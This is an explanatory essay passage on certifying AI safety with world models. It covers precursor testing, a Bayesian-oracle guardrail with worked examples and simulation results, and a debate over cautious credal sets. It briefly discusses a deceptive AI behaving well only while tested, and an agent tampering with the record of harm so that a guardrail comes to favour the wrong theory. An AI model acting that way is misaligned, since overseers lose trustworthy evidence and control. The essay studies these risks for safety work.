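Testers can learn faster from events that precede a catastrophe and happen more often. Suppose a chemical plant explodes only if the pressure surges and a relief valve then sticks. The world model puts the probability of a surge at no more than 0.01 per run, and the probability that the valve sticks, given a surge, at no more than 0.01. Multiplying these gives the certified bound of 0.0001 on the probability of an explosion per run.

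If surges actually happen in 10% of runs, the chance of an explosion is 0.001, as in the previous example. A sceptic who bets on surges needs about 21 runs to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 2,100 for one who bets on explosions. The chance of an explosion during those 21 runs is about 2%.

But the error could also be in the valve. If surges happen in 1% of runs and the valve sticks in 10% of them, the chance of an explosion is again 0.001, but the sceptic can't detect the error by counting surges. Catching the faulty valve takes about 21 surges, or 2,100 runs. Engineers can avoid the wait by pressurizing the valve on purpose. About 300 successful trials of the valve and 300 runs without a surge would support each limit at the 95% level. These 600 tests are a fiftieth of the 30,000 runs needed to support the bound directly.

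The saving depends on the model's structure being correct. Explosions must be possible only through a surge, because no amount of data about surges and valves would reveal another cause. The valve must also behave in a trial as it does in a real surge. If the cold weather that causes surges also freezes valves, trials on warm days will make the plant look safer than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, a standard engineering method that multiplies failure rates in this way and, as with the two pumps, assumes that failures are independent.

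Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive AI system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. So if the environment contains other AI systems, staged precursors may show only how those systems act under observation.

### Cautious but plausible theories

A guardrail can assess each action just before a system takes it, instead of certifying the whole system in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses a list of theories. Each theory is a precise world model that predicts the data and gives every action a probability of harm. The guardrail updates its probabilities for the theories by Bayes' rule, and blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

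To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 |
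| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps theories A and B and puts the chance of harm at no more than 0.002. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 0.05. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the bound is 0.90. The average chance of harm over all the theories is about 0.023.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the guardrail keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the bound is never below the true chance of harm. In the proof, a sceptic bets against the true theory, using the average prediction of all the theories on the list. The sceptic's wealth always equals the true theory's prior divided by its posterior. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior with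 probability at most δ.

The remaining theories therefore form a credal set of hypotheses that the data have not yet rejected, like the intervals of unrejected failure probabilities that Kueffner and colleagues computed. The guarantee holds however the data are generated, but only if the true theory is on the list. Infra-Bayesian learners were designed to avoid this assumption. Bengio and colleagues name a version that works with partial theories as an open problem.

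A simpler rule provably works if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the theory with the largest product, which is D in the example. With enough data, the chance of harm that this theory predicts is at least the true chance. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell when the protection begins.

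The guardrails were tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average reward of each action, so there were 1,024 theories, one for each possible string. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. Otherwise, the game ended after 25 actions. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over the theories.

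The theorem offers little help in choosing a useful α here. With equal priors on 1,024 theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, at the cautious end of the scale, and more theories would require an even lower α. The risk allowed for each action also adds up over time, as model errors do. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would die in 93% of games of 25 actions. In the experiment, many agents died at the 10% limit even when the guardrail knew the true theory.

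Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system records it. The data can't separate the two until the recording fails, so with a small enough α the guardrail is likely to keep both. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm. Once the recording has failed, the data will favour the theory about recorded harm, which is the wrong one.

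### Whether caution helps

In a LessWrong discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter argued that an inspectable infra-Bayesian model with enough predictive power would very likely be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The commenter added that being conservative "doesn't seem to buy much", because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world at all. Their example was code that may contain a zero-day, a security flaw that nobody has discovered yet. They argued that a model that can't distinguish such code from safe code will never allow any code to run, and that a model that can would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI that wrote the code.

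Suppose 1% of programs contain a dangerous flaw, and a program may run only if its chance of having one is at most 0.1%. A model that can't tell programs apart assigns every program at least a 1% chance of a flaw, so it blocks them all. To let 90% of programs run within that limit, a model would have to place at least 91% of the flawed ones in the 10% it rejects. Widening the credal set can only raise the upper probability of a flaw, so it can block more programs but can't help the model distinguish flawed programs from safe ones.

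One of the authors replied that the model needs to predict only the quantities mentioned in the specification, and only for outputs the AI system might produce. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, given some assumptions, without predicting its users. The critic answered that safety-relevant quantities can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. The author agreed that some specifications would need a very capable model, but expected others, such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer", to need a much less capable one.

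The critic also asked how a system that has to satisfy a million models at once could do anything. The author answered that models that disagree about the details can still agree about what matters. For example, any particular floor plan for a randomly chosen building may have a probability below one in a million, yet the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. This is the best case for credal sets. A set can be enormous and still give a low upper probability of harm, because disagreement among its models about other things does not raise that probability.

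In the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. The first reply convinces me that the assumptions should be written down, but writing them down doesn't make them any easier to get right. The second shows at most that a good predictor can exist, possibly only inside a network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to include people.

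How much the caution hinders the car depends on the situation, even within a single model. The set that allowed pedestrians to move in any way at up to 12 metres per second did not hinder the car when the pedestrian was 30 metres from the road. Under the same set, someone standing 3 metres away could be in front of the car in a quarter of a second, so the car could hardly drive through a town. Its designers would need a narrower claim, for example that a person facing away from the road steps into it within the next second with probability at most 0.0001. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 observations with no such step, but cameras at busy crossings could collect them without putting anyone at risk.
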